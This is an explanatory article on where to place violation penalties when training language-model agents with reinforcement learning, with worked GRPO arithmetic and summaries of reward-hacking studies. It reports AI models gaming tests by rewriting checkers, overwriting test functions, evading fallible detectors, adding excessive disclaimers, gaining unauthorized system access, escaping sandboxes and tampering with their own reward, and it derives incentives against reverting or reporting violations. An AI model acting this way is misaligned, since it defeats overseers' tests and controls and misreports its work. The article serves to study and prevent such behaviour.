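# Where to place violation penalties when training language-model agents with reinforcement learning

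## Training agents on whole trajectories, and where a penalty can enter

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a search engine, and reading what they return. To improve an agent with reinforcement learning, developers have it attempt a task several times, score each attempt with a program, and update the model's weights to make the actions in the better-scored attempts more likely. The score is called the task reward. For coding agents, it is usually 1 if the tests pass at the end of the attempt and 0 if they fail.

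The task reward doesn't depend on how the agent completed the task. An agent told to fix a bug without touching certain files may touch them anyway and still pass the tests. A violation is an action that breaks a stated rule or goes beyond what the agent had permission to do. The obvious remedy is a violation penalty, in which the trainer (the person or team running the training) deducts an amount λ, in units of task reward, for each violation. The trainer can apply this deduction at any of several steps in the calculation that turns the agent's actions into changes in the model's weights. The model can learn quite different things from the same λ depending on the step, so this section begins with the calculation.

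### Sampling a trajectory

A trajectory, or rollout ($\tau$), is one complete attempt at a task. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a sequence that starts with the task prompt $x$. Each step $k$ adds the model's output $a_k$ (its reasoning and a tool call) and the tool's response $o_k$. After $T$ steps, the model gives its final answer $\hat y$. For a coding agent, the final state of the repository usually serves as the answer.

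Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the sampling loop for an agent that uses a search engine in *Search-R1*. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it completes a search query. The program running the model extracts the query, runs it, and appends the results to the text, and the model continues from there. If the model stops without producing a query or an answer, the program inserts a message that the action was incorrect and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches the limit on actions. Coding agents follow the same pattern with shell commands and file edits instead of queries, and their trajectories get long. The terminal agents trained in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) could take up to 64 turns and fill a context of 65,536 tokens.

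A trajectory therefore mixes text that the model wrote with text that it only read. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$P_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_k\mid H_k)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_k\mid H_k,a_k)\ \cdot\ \pi_\theta(\hat y\mid H_{T+1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model with weights $\theta$ viewed as a probability distribution over what to write next, and $H_k$ is everything that came before step $k$. Training can change the $\pi_\theta$ factors but not how a shell responds to a command. Trainers therefore mask the tool outputs, so these tokens stay in the context, where the model can use them, but contribute nothing to the loss, the quantity that the update minimizes. Without the mask, an update after a successful run would also train the model to write out the search results or test logs in its context. Jin and colleagues introduced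 their mask to keep training stable, and masking has since become routine. Because of the mask, a penalty can apply only to tokens the model wrote, such as the command that edited a forbidden file, and not to the message the editor printed afterwards.

### From a score to an update

A policy-gradient method takes each token that the model generated and computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more probable in its context. It multiplies this direction by a signed number, the advantage, and adds up the results:

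$$\hat g=\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the token, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the trajectory's raw score. This gives the right direction on average, but the estimate is noisy, and with scores of 0 and 1 a failure would never lower any token's probability. In practice, the trainer therefore subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected score, so that the advantage measures how much better or worse than expected the trajectory scored.

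Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on training language models from human feedback, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the remaining reward from any point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons for doing without a critic. The critic is typically about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train the critic to be accurate at every token, because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

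Critics are still used. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that PPO generally led when each update drew on few trajectories, while GRPO caught up as the batches grew. On their terminal tasks, GRPO matched PPO only at the largest batch tried, 2,048 trajectories, and that comparison rests on one training run per setting. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers went back to PPO, partly because a critic and turn-level credit let them penalize an erroneous tool call without uniformly affecting the whole trajectory. Plain GRPO cannot do this, as its formula shows.

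### The GRPO objective, term by term

For one task, the trainer samples a group of $G$ trajectories from the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Trajectory $i$ receives reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \sigma_r=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

The update then adjusts the weights to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{t\,:\,I_{i,t}=1}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

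The mask $I_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for tool output, and $n_i$ is the number of generated tokens in trajectory $i$.

The group mean $\bar r$ is the baseline, so a success earns more credit when the rest of its group fails than when the rest succeeds.

Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ puts groups with different spreads of reward on one scale. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantages stay the same if the trainer adds a constant to every reward or multiplies every reward by the same positive number. For example, a reward of 10 for success instead of 1 would give the same advantages. This result doesn't cover a penalty that falls on only some of the trajectories, which needs its own section. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula gives 0/0, and by convention the advantage is 0.

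The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It starts at 1 and drifts if the trainer takes several update steps on the same batch. Clipping removes the incentive to let it drift far. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026), a training method for a financial-advice agent, uses ε = 0.2. With that value, if a token had probability 0.10 at sampling, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or 0.08 when it is negative. When the trainer makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

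The last term, the KL penalty, is β times an estimate of how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, whereas *AgentOmnia* (2026) dropped the term for agent tasks because it found that the term held back improvement.

The advantage $A_i$ has no token index, so every generated token in a trajectory gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a careful diagnosis or a forbidden edit. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that the algorithm is the same whether an output is a single response or a long sequence of alternating actions and observations.

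### Eight rollouts of one repair task

All the calculations that follow use one small example. A coding agent must repair a failing test and may edit files in only one directory. The trainer samples eight rollouts. Rollouts 1 to 4 succeed, and 5 to 8 fail. Rollouts 1, 2 and 5 also edit a file outside the directory. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for now.

| Rollout | Test repaired | Forbidden edit | Reward | Advantage |
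|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | yes | no | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | yes | no | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | no | yes | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | no | no | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 4/8 = 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Some software divides by $G-1$ inside the square root, which would shrink all eight numbers by about 6 percent.)

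Rollouts 1 and 2 receive the same advantage as rollouts 3 and 4. Apart from the effect of trajectory length through $n_i$, the update therefore reinforces the command that edited the forbidden file as strongly as the legitimate repair in rollout 3. Rollout 5 gets a negative advantage, but only because it failed, and its advantage is no lower than that of the three rollouts that failed within the rules.

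On balance, this group pushes the model slightly towards forbidden edits, because two of the three violating rollouts succeeded, compared with two of the five clean ones. The violating rollouts have an average advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.33, and the clean ones average (1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = −0.2. If both kinds had succeeded at the same rate, both averages would have been zero.

In real training, whether violations tend to be rewarded depends on the violation. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews a coding model's trajectories on its training tasks, where the tests score only the final state of the repository. Overall, 59.99 percent of the trajectories passed. Among those that retrieved an existing solution, for instance by finding the original fix online, 72.34 percent passed. Such retrieval occurred in only 4.32 percent of trajectories, but an outcome reward would be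 expected to strengthen it. Trajectories that tampered with the tests passed less often, at 47.29 percent, in environments that the team had already hardened against known leaks. These rates pool many tasks, whereas GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so they do not translate directly into advantages. For example, the pass rate for tampering may be low simply because tampering is more common on hard problems.

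Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as checking a precondition before acting. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. The paper also gives one reason such habits can last. If the coding agent improves until all eight rollouts repair the test, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0. The task reward then supplies no further gradient, even if all eight rollouts edit the forbidden file.

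The calculation above assumes one reward and one advantage per rollout, but real systems do not always guarantee this. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents through the same harness (the program that manages context, tools and control flow) that runs them in deployment. Such a harness may summarize the context or start subagents, which splits a single rollout into several training samples. In their coding runs, only 36 percent of rollouts produced a single sample. The average was 2.4 samples per rollout, each inheriting the rollout's reward. Some training frameworks compute the group statistics over samples. If rollout 1 split into three samples and the others stayed whole, the group would contain ten samples with a mean reward of 0.6, and the advantages would become +0.82 and −1.22, even though the agents' behavior had not changed. He and colleagues argue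 for computing the statistics per rollout, as the example does.

### Six places for the deduction

Trainers have put penalties, or devices that do the work of penalties, at six points in this procedure. They often combine them.

- The final score. The trainer subtracts λ from the total reward of the trajectory, so that rollout 1 scores 1 − λ and rollout 5 scores −λ. Liu does this with a deduction of 10 when the agent breaks a financial compliance rule.

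- A step reward. The deduction attaches to the action that broke the rule. Li and Shi use a rule engine that checks each action as it happens and places −λ on the tokens of the offending one.

- The advantage. The trainer normalizes the task reward first and brings in the penalty afterwards, so with λ = 0.5 taken off directly, rollout 1 would go from +1 to +0.5. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, normalize the violations as well, separately from the reward, before combining the two.

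- A gate that zeroes the reward. A violation cancels whatever the trajectory earned, which turns rollouts 1 and 2 into failures but costs rollout 5 nothing, since it had nothing to lose. Liu gates part of the reward in this way: one invented tool name sets the correctness score to zero, however good the rest of the call.

- Removal from the update. The trainer masks every token of the trajectory, which stops the update from reinforcing the violation but does not discourage it either. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes this treatment for malformed rollouts, and in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) truncated rollouts drop out of the update while their rewards still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation.

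- A constraint with an adjustable multiplier. Instead of fixing λ, the trainer fixes a tolerated rate of violations, and λ rises while the measured rate is above it and falls while the rate is below. Girgis and colleagues set the tolerated rate at 1 percent in a test environment; at that setting the coding agent, with violations in three rollouts out of eight, would see its λ go up.

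## Deducting the penalty at the end of the episode

The simplest way to penalize a violation is to subtract λ from the trajectory's final score. The trainer only needs to know whether the agent broke the rule at any point in the trajectory. The rest of the GRPO calculation stays the same, so the deduction also applies to steps that didn't break the rule. Even when λ is half the task reward, the update can still reinforce a trajectory that breaks the rule and completes the task.

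### The break-even penalty

Let $s_i$ be 1 if trajectory $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $v_i$ be 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The reward is then $r_i = s_i - \lambda v_i$. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds and a share $q$ violates the rule, the group's mean reward is $p-\lambda q$. A trajectory that succeeds with a violation scores $1-\lambda$, and its distance from the mean is

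$$(1-\lambda)-(p-\lambda q)=(1-p)-\lambda(1-q)$$

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this number but not its sign. The violating success therefore gets a negative advantage only if

$$\lambda>\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Deducting a penalty λ from each violating trajectory also lowers the mean reward, which serves as the baseline. If a fraction q of the trajectories violate the rule, the baseline drops by λq, so the penalty lowers a violating trajectory's advantage by only λ(1 − q). In the running example, four of the eight trajectories succeed and three violate the rule. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a successful trajectory that violates the rule has a negative advantage only if λ exceeds 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

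Suppose the trainer sets λ to 0.5. Rollouts 1 and 2 score 0.5, rollouts 3 and 4 score 1, rollout 5 scores −0.5, and the three clean failures score 0. The mean is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.496. Rollouts 1 and 2 still have a positive advantage of (0.5 − 0.3125)/0.496 = +0.38. The table shows the same calculation for other penalties.

| λ | Violating success (1, 2) | Clean success (3, 4) | Clean failure (6, 7, 8) | Violating failure (5) |
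|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.38 | +1.39 | −0.63 | −1.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | +1.46 | −0.37 | −1.83 |
| 1 | −0.21 | +1.46 | −0.21 | −1.88 |
| 2 | −0.77 | +1.29 | +0.26 | −1.81 |

At λ = 1, a violating success gets the same reward as a clean failure. At λ = 2, clean failures get a positive advantage, so the update reinforces those trajectories even though they did not repair the test. This happens once λ exceeds p/q, which is 1.33 here, because the penalties then pull the group's mean reward below zero.

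A penalty below 0.8 can still discourage violations. In the example, two-thirds of the violating rollouts succeed, compared with two-fifths of the clean ones, so any λ above 2/3 − 2/5 = 0.27 gives the violating rollouts a lower average reward. Whether this is enough depends on how similar the violations are. If rollouts 1, 2 and 5 all ran much the same forbidden command, their advantages at λ = 0.5 add up to −0.88, and (leaving aside trajectory length) the update makes that command less likely. But if rollout 5 edited an irrelevant file, while rollouts 1 and 2 edited the file that made the test pass, the update discourages the irrelevant edit and reinforces the one that made the test pass. Only a penalty above the break-even value of 0.8 prevents the successful violation from being reinforced.

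### Why harder tasks need larger penalties

On a hard task, few rollouts succeed, so the mean reward is low and a success is far above it. Canceling that advantage takes a larger penalty. Each violation also raises the break-even penalty by lowering the mean. The following groups of eight show both effects.

| Successes | Violations | Break-even λ for a violating success | λ above which clean failures gain |
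|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.2 | 2.33 |
| 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3.5 | 0.17 |

The trainer can choose a λ that discourages violating successes without encouraging clean failures in the first two groups, but not in the last two. Such a λ exists only when $p>q$, meaning that successes outnumber violations. On harder tasks, where this condition fails, the trainer has to either leave violating successes undiscouraged or encourage clean failures.

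Encouraging clean failures is sometimes right. If the agent can't repair the test without leaving its directory, it should stop and report the problem. But a score based only on success and violation gives an agent that investigated and reported the problem the same reward as one that did nothing.

The last row also shows that λ = 1 is not a safe default. With that penalty, a violating success never outscores a clean failure, but it can still get a positive advantage. If five other rollouts break the rule and fail, each scores −1, while the one violating success scores 0 and gets an advantage of +1.29. If all eight rollouts violate the rule, every reward falls by λ, and by Vojnovic and Yun's result, the advantages don't change, however large λ is.

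The break-even penalty also changes during training. If the agent improves until six of the eight rollouts succeed while three still violate the rule, the break-even falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and a penalty of 0.5, previously too small, becomes sufficient. If violations spread before the agent finds clean solutions, the break-even rises instead. A modest penalty can therefore work if the agent learns clean solutions in time.

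### Flat penalties in Countdown-Code

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of this modest kind in *Countdown-Code*. Their model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another, and it returns both files. It can solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the puzzle or the checking code so that its answer passes. The researchers first had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which roughly 1.2 percent cheated. They then trained it with GRPO on groups of eight rollouts. Without a penalty, the trained model cheated on more than 96 percent of puzzles in the final evaluation.

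In the penalized runs, an honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a successful cheat earned 1 − λ, with λ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A successful cheat therefore always earned more than an honest failure. Cheating still fell below 20 percent at every setting, and larger penalties worked better. The share of puzzles the model solved honestly rose throughout training.

The break-even formula suggests why. This reward penalizes only cheating that succeeds, so every violation counts as a success, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) reduces to the failure rate of the clean rollouts. A penalty of 0.75 starts to reduce cheating once honest attempts succeed more than 25 percent of the time, whereas a penalty of 0.25 does so only above 75 percent. The model could reach that level, since the same training brought it to an honest success rate of about 78 percent when the researchers removed the cheating examples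 before the imitation stage. On puzzles beyond the model's ability, none of the three penalties would have been enough.

The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training set. Khalifa and colleagues had another language model look for cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests. As the penalty rose, the cheating rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on LeetCodeDataset, which is harder. Before this training, the model's rate on HumanEval was 0.03, so the penalty prevented most of the increase there but not all of it.

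Prompts that forbade tampering suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did, but honest performance collapsed, in one case to zero. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning started kept cheating near zero and gave the best honest performance. Filtering requires a reliable check of every example, but only once, whereas the penalty requires a detector on every rollout. This environment has two advantages that most agent training lacks. Comparing the returned files with the originals catches any successful cheat, and each episode is a single response.

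### Charging per violation, zeroing the reward and removing the trajectory

A trainer who can detect violations need not subtract the same amount from every rollout that has one. To compare the alternatives, suppose rollout 1 contains three forbidden edits and rollouts 2 and 5 contain one each.

| Treatment | 1 | 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat deduction of 0.5 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +1.39 | −1.64 | −0.63 |
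| 0.5 for each edit | −1.24 | +0.56 | +1.46 | −1.24 | −0.34 |
| Reward set to zero | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Trajectory removed | none | none | +1.22 | none | −0.82 |

Under a flat deduction, an agent that has already broken the rule once has no reason to avoid breaking it again. Deducting λ for each violation gives it one, and rollout 1's advantage drops to −1.24. But the larger deduction from rollout 1 also lowers the group's mean reward, so the advantage of rollout 2, which made a single edit, rises from +0.38 to +0.56. A success with $m$ violations gets a negative advantage only if λ exceeds $(1-p)/(m-\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the group's average number of violations. For rollout 2, this threshold is 1.33, up from 0.8 under the flat deduction. If a success has no more violations than average, no λ makes its advantage negative.

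Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a penalty of this kind for single responses in counseling and creative writing. Their main reward came from a model of human preferences. During training, a second language model looked for bad habits that this reward seemed to encourage, and a judge deducted 0.5 for each listed habit found in a response, however often it occurred. A filter kept duplicates off the list so that the same habit wasn't penalized twice. Towards the end of training, the average score on an external counseling benchmark was 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without. On a creative-writing benchmark, it was 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without. The paper did not compare this method with a flat deduction, so the results favor penalizing these habits but don't show that counting them works better.

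Zeroing the reward removes the need to choose λ. As long as the group contains a clean success, a violating success falls below the mean, whatever the values of p and q. But if every success in the group broke the rule, all eight rewards are 0 and the group provides no training signal. A deduction larger than 1 would still give those violating successes lower rewards than the clean failures.

The table's figures for removal assume that the trainer also excludes the flagged trajectories from the mean and standard deviation. If it kept them in, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* does with truncated rollouts, the other rollouts would have advantages of +1 and −1. Either way, removal does not discourage the violation, which matters most when the detector misses a violation. Suppose it catches rollouts 1 and 5 but misses rollout 2. With removal, rollout 2 gets an advantage of +1, and nothing in the group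 offsets it. With a flat deduction of 1, rollout 2 gets +1.13, but rollouts 1 and 5 get −0.38 and −1.89, so a command common to all three still becomes less likely.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) observed a failure of this kind in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. A correct solution earned 3.0, with another 0.5 for code that compiled. They ran each configuration ten times, with 16 rollouts per problem. In one configuration, they removed every rollout that exact labels marked as a hack, and hacking still took over in four of the ten runs. The labels marked a rollout as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and did not otherwise solve the problem. Rollouts that overwrote the tests but also contained a correct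 solution stayed in the update with their full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests.

The obvious fix is to remove more rollouts. In a medical-advice task where the hack was to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, Wong and colleagues combined removal with a detector set to flag liberally and an easier set of questions. The hacking rate fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and accuracy dropped by only 1.2 points. A penalty based on the same type of detector, without the liberal flagging or easier questions, had not reduced hacking. In a biography-writing task, however, removal did slightly worse than a penalty. Liberal flagging also leaves less usable training data, since some groups lose so many rollouts that the remaining ones all have the same reward and contribute no gradient.

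### Penalties that rely on an imperfect detector

So far, apart from the missed rollout above, the trainer has known which trajectories broke the rule. With a fallible detector, some violations go unpunished and some honest attempts lose reward. Wong and colleagues calculate the effect on the incentive to hack for a detector that is right 90 percent of the time and a penalty of 3.0, the same size as the reward for a correct solution. A hack earns 3.5 and is penalized nine times out of ten, so its average reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35 percent of the problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55, minus 0.3 for false alarms, which leaves 1.25, only 0.45 more than a hack.

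The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let $c$ be the success rate of honest attempts, $d$ the share of violations that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. If violations always succeed, honesty has the higher expected reward when

$$\lambda>\frac{1-c}{d-f}$$

with λ in units of the reward for success. A perfect detector has $d=1$ and $f=0$, which brings back the honest failure rate from Countdown-Code. The 90 percent detector needs a λ above 0.65/0.8 = 0.81. If its accuracy falls to 70 percent, the requirement doubles to 0.65/0.4 = 1.63.

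Wong and colleagues also trained with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the correctness reward, using a real detector that read the model's internal activations. On held-out responses from the coding environment, the detector caught 51 percent of hacks and flagged 9.6 percent of the other responses. Putting these rates into the condition gives a required λ of about 1.6. The experiments fit this rough estimate. Penalties of 0.5 did nothing to stop hacking, most runs with the ordinary penalty of 1 still ended in hacking, and suppression improved as the penalty grew. The estimate optimistically assumes that the detection rates stay fixed, but training against a fallible detector can teach a model to evade detection instead of avoiding the violation.

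Larger penalties caused other problems. Besides a penalty that applied only above a threshold, the researchers tried a progressive one, proportional to the detector's score, so almost every response lost some reward. At twice the correctness reward, the average deduction came close to the reward for solving the problem, and 40 percent of the runs degenerated into responses that solved almost nothing. The running example shows a mild version of this problem, where clean failures gain from a large λ.

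Hacking was also less common on easier problems, with or without the penalty. Without it, all runs ended in hacking on problems that the model initially solved 20 percent of the time. On problems that it initially solved 49 percent of the time, 60 percent of runs ended in hacking, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average. A trainer who can't raise λ without hurting honest attempts may therefore do better to lower the break-even by adding tasks that the model can solve legitimately.

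If the detector sometimes misses violations, zeroing the reward also leaves an incentive to violate on tasks that the agent cannot solve honestly. A clean attempt earns 0, while a violation earns the full reward when the detector misses it and 0 when it is caught, so the expected reward for violating is positive. A deduction can make that expected reward negative, because a caught violation then scores below 0.

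### Safety scores for the whole trajectory

All of these schemes reduce the task reward when the agent commits a violation. Two recent methods instead make safety part of the trajectory's score, which lets the trainer distinguish better from worse conduct within the same group.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) samples four trajectories per task and has a language-model judge compare each pair. A trajectory earns 1 for each comparison in which the judge finds it safer and more appropriate, and 0.5 for each tie. The trainer adds a reward for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty for excessive length, but it uses no λ. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests to agents, fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and its refusal rate on those requests rose from 74 to 87 percent. The size of this gain is uncertain because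 the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 across six repeat runs with identical settings. Phi-4, which had refused many harmless requests, became more useful but also more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in its input.

The researchers also tried replacing the pairwise judgments with a label of appropriate or inappropriate for each trajectory. These labels give no signal when the judge rates all four trajectories alike, and they did worse on most safety measures. The clearest difference was in attacks hidden in tool outputs, which succeeded 44 percent of the time with labels and 33 percent with pairwise judgments. But if all four trajectories break a rule and the judge prefers one of them, pairwise judgments give that one an above-average safety score, so training may reinforce the least bad violation. A trainer with a strict rule would also need a fixed penalty.

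*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores each trajectory against a checklist written for its task. The items cover tool choice, tool arguments, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Programs check nearly all the items, and breaking a non-negotiable one gives its whole category a penalty score. Training Qwen3-8B with these scores reduced its average risk across four safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9 percent. Risk fell to 24.2 percent with a rule-based reward that dropped to zero for unsafe tool use, and to 26.0 percent with a safety classifier that awarded +1 or −1. Accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 83.7 to 79.5 percent with the checklist, about as much as with the classifier and slightly more than with the rule.

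The advantage over zeroing was much smaller for the larger Qwen3-14B, at 24.8 against 26.4 percent. A third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost the ability to make working tool calls when trained with the coarser rewards but kept it with the checklist. The checklist also contains more information about each task than a single yes-or-no judgment, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deducting versus zeroing. It does suggest that recording the kind of violation helps when the penalty stays at the end of the episode.

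### What laboratories do with flagged trajectories

Much of the practice Anthropic has described concerns repairing the training tasks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after finding signs of reward hacking. One sign was that the model had learned to add excessive disclaimers in response to a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared and changed the training environments. During a freeze on environment changes that began in April and lasted about a month, it flagged more than 10 percent of its environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated each one only after a fix.

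After models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations that summer, Anthropic also introduced a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". It did not explain the modification or say whether a flagged rollout loses reward, is excluded from the update or simply ends. The wording suggests that the company sees a drawback in using every alarm directly in the reward. For a similar reason, Anthropic tries not to train on the model's written reasoning, although it found that some runs had done so by accident.

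To find out what happens without such precautions, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The company's released models did not do this to the same degree in the same simulations. If a penalty is so small that violations still increase the total reward, training may therefore encourage misbehavior well beyond breaking the rule the penalty was meant to enforce.

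## How credit and blame spread over a long series of tool calls

Suppose rollout 1 of the repair task took 40 tool calls. In the first 11, the agent read code and ran the failing test. At call 12 it edited the forbidden file, and it needed the remaining 28 calls to finish the repair. Under an end-of-episode penalty of 1, all 40 calls get the rollout's advantage of −0.21. A single rollout doesn't show which call to blame, and over many rollouts only part of the blame cancels.

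### Which blame averages out

Let $q(H)$ be the probability that a trajectory with history $H$ will contain a violation by the time it ends. Averaged over many samples, and before any normalization, the penalty contributes the following to the advantage of call $a_t$:

$$-\lambda\,\big[\,q(H_t,a_t)-q(H_t)\,\big]$$

A call therefore receives lasting blame only to the extent that it made a violation more likely. By calls 13 to 40 the violation has already happened, so $q$ is 1 before and after each call, and the difference is zero.

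To see how the blame cancels, suppose that after the forbidden edit the agent runs the tests 80 percent of the time and opens another file 20 percent of the time. The penalty pushes down whichever option the agent happened to take. It hits the tests four times as often, but the gradient for the rarer option is four times as large, so the two pushes offset each other. (Under GRPO the cancellation is only approximate, because the group's standard deviation also depends on whether the rollout goes on to succeed.)

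Calls before the violation can also receive blame. Suppose the agent opened the forbidden file at call 9, which raised the chance of a violation from 10 to 30 percent. Call 9 then receives average blame of 0.2λ. If the chance was still 30 percent just before the agent edited the file at call 12, the edit receives 0.7λ. The blame on call 9 is correct because opening the file made the edit more likely, but it may be unwelcome if the rule allows reading and forbids only editing.

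Blame on calls made after a violation cancels on average but still adds variance. In a group of eight rollouts with three violations, little of it cancels, and the later calls affect the update at full strength. As a rough estimate, suppose the violation occurs at call 12 of 40 and the calls' gradients are uncorrelated and about equally large. Then 28/40, or 70 percent, of the noise from the penalty comes from calls that cannot have caused the violation. If the trajectory has 200 calls instead, the share is 94 percent. Tao and colleagues likewise note that the variance of outcome-only training grows as trajectories lengthen to tens or hundreds of calls.

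The standard remedy is reward-to-go, which credits each call only with rewards that arrive from that step onward. A penalty placed at call 12 would then not affect the credit for calls 13 to 40. By the same rough estimate, the trainer could reach the same precision with less than a third of the rollouts. But an end-of-episode score isn't tied to a particular step, so a person or program has to find the step where the violation occurred first.

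### Undoing or reporting a violation

What does a flat penalty teach the agent to do after it has broken the rule? The answer here is a derivation from the reward, not an experimental result. Suppose that at call 20 the agent can either revert the forbidden edit or leave it in place. Both choices lead to the same deduction, so the difference in expected reward is

$$\big[P(\text{success}\mid\text{revert})-\lambda\big]-\big[P(\text{success}\mid\text{leave})-\lambda\big]=P(\text{success}\mid\text{revert})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{leave})$$

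However large λ is, the penalty no longer gives the agent an incentive to undo the damage, and the task reward may favor leaving it in place. If the test passes 90 percent of the time with the edit and 50 percent without it, reverting lowers the agent's expected task reward by 0.4.

A trainer who wants the agent to revert could restore part of the deduction when it does. In this example, the restored amount has to exceed 0.4. It also has to stay below λ, or else the agent can break the rule and then revert without a net penalty. A detector that checks only the files' final state automatically restores all of λ. This encourages repair, but it also lets the agent make a forbidden change, learn something from it, and undo it before the episode ends.

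Whether the penalty discourages honest reporting depends on the detector. If it catches every violation, reporting one doesn't change the deduction. If it catches a share $d$, and a report always leads to the deduction, then an agent loses $d\lambda$ on average by staying silent and $\lambda$ by reporting, so reporting lowers its expected reward by $(1-d)\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a detector that catches 51 percent of violations, the rate Wong and colleagues measured for hacks in their coding environment, that difference is 0.49. Raising the penalty increases it. The trainer can avoid the problem by reducing the deduction for reported violations.

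These are averages. In any one sample, a call that reverts the edit has the same advantage as the edit itself, so training on small batches can by chance push the agent away from reverting.

### When tool calls as a group receive negative credit

The discussion so far has covered single tool calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adds up the credit on all tool calls in a group of rollouts. The paper is about failure, but the same arithmetic applies to violations.

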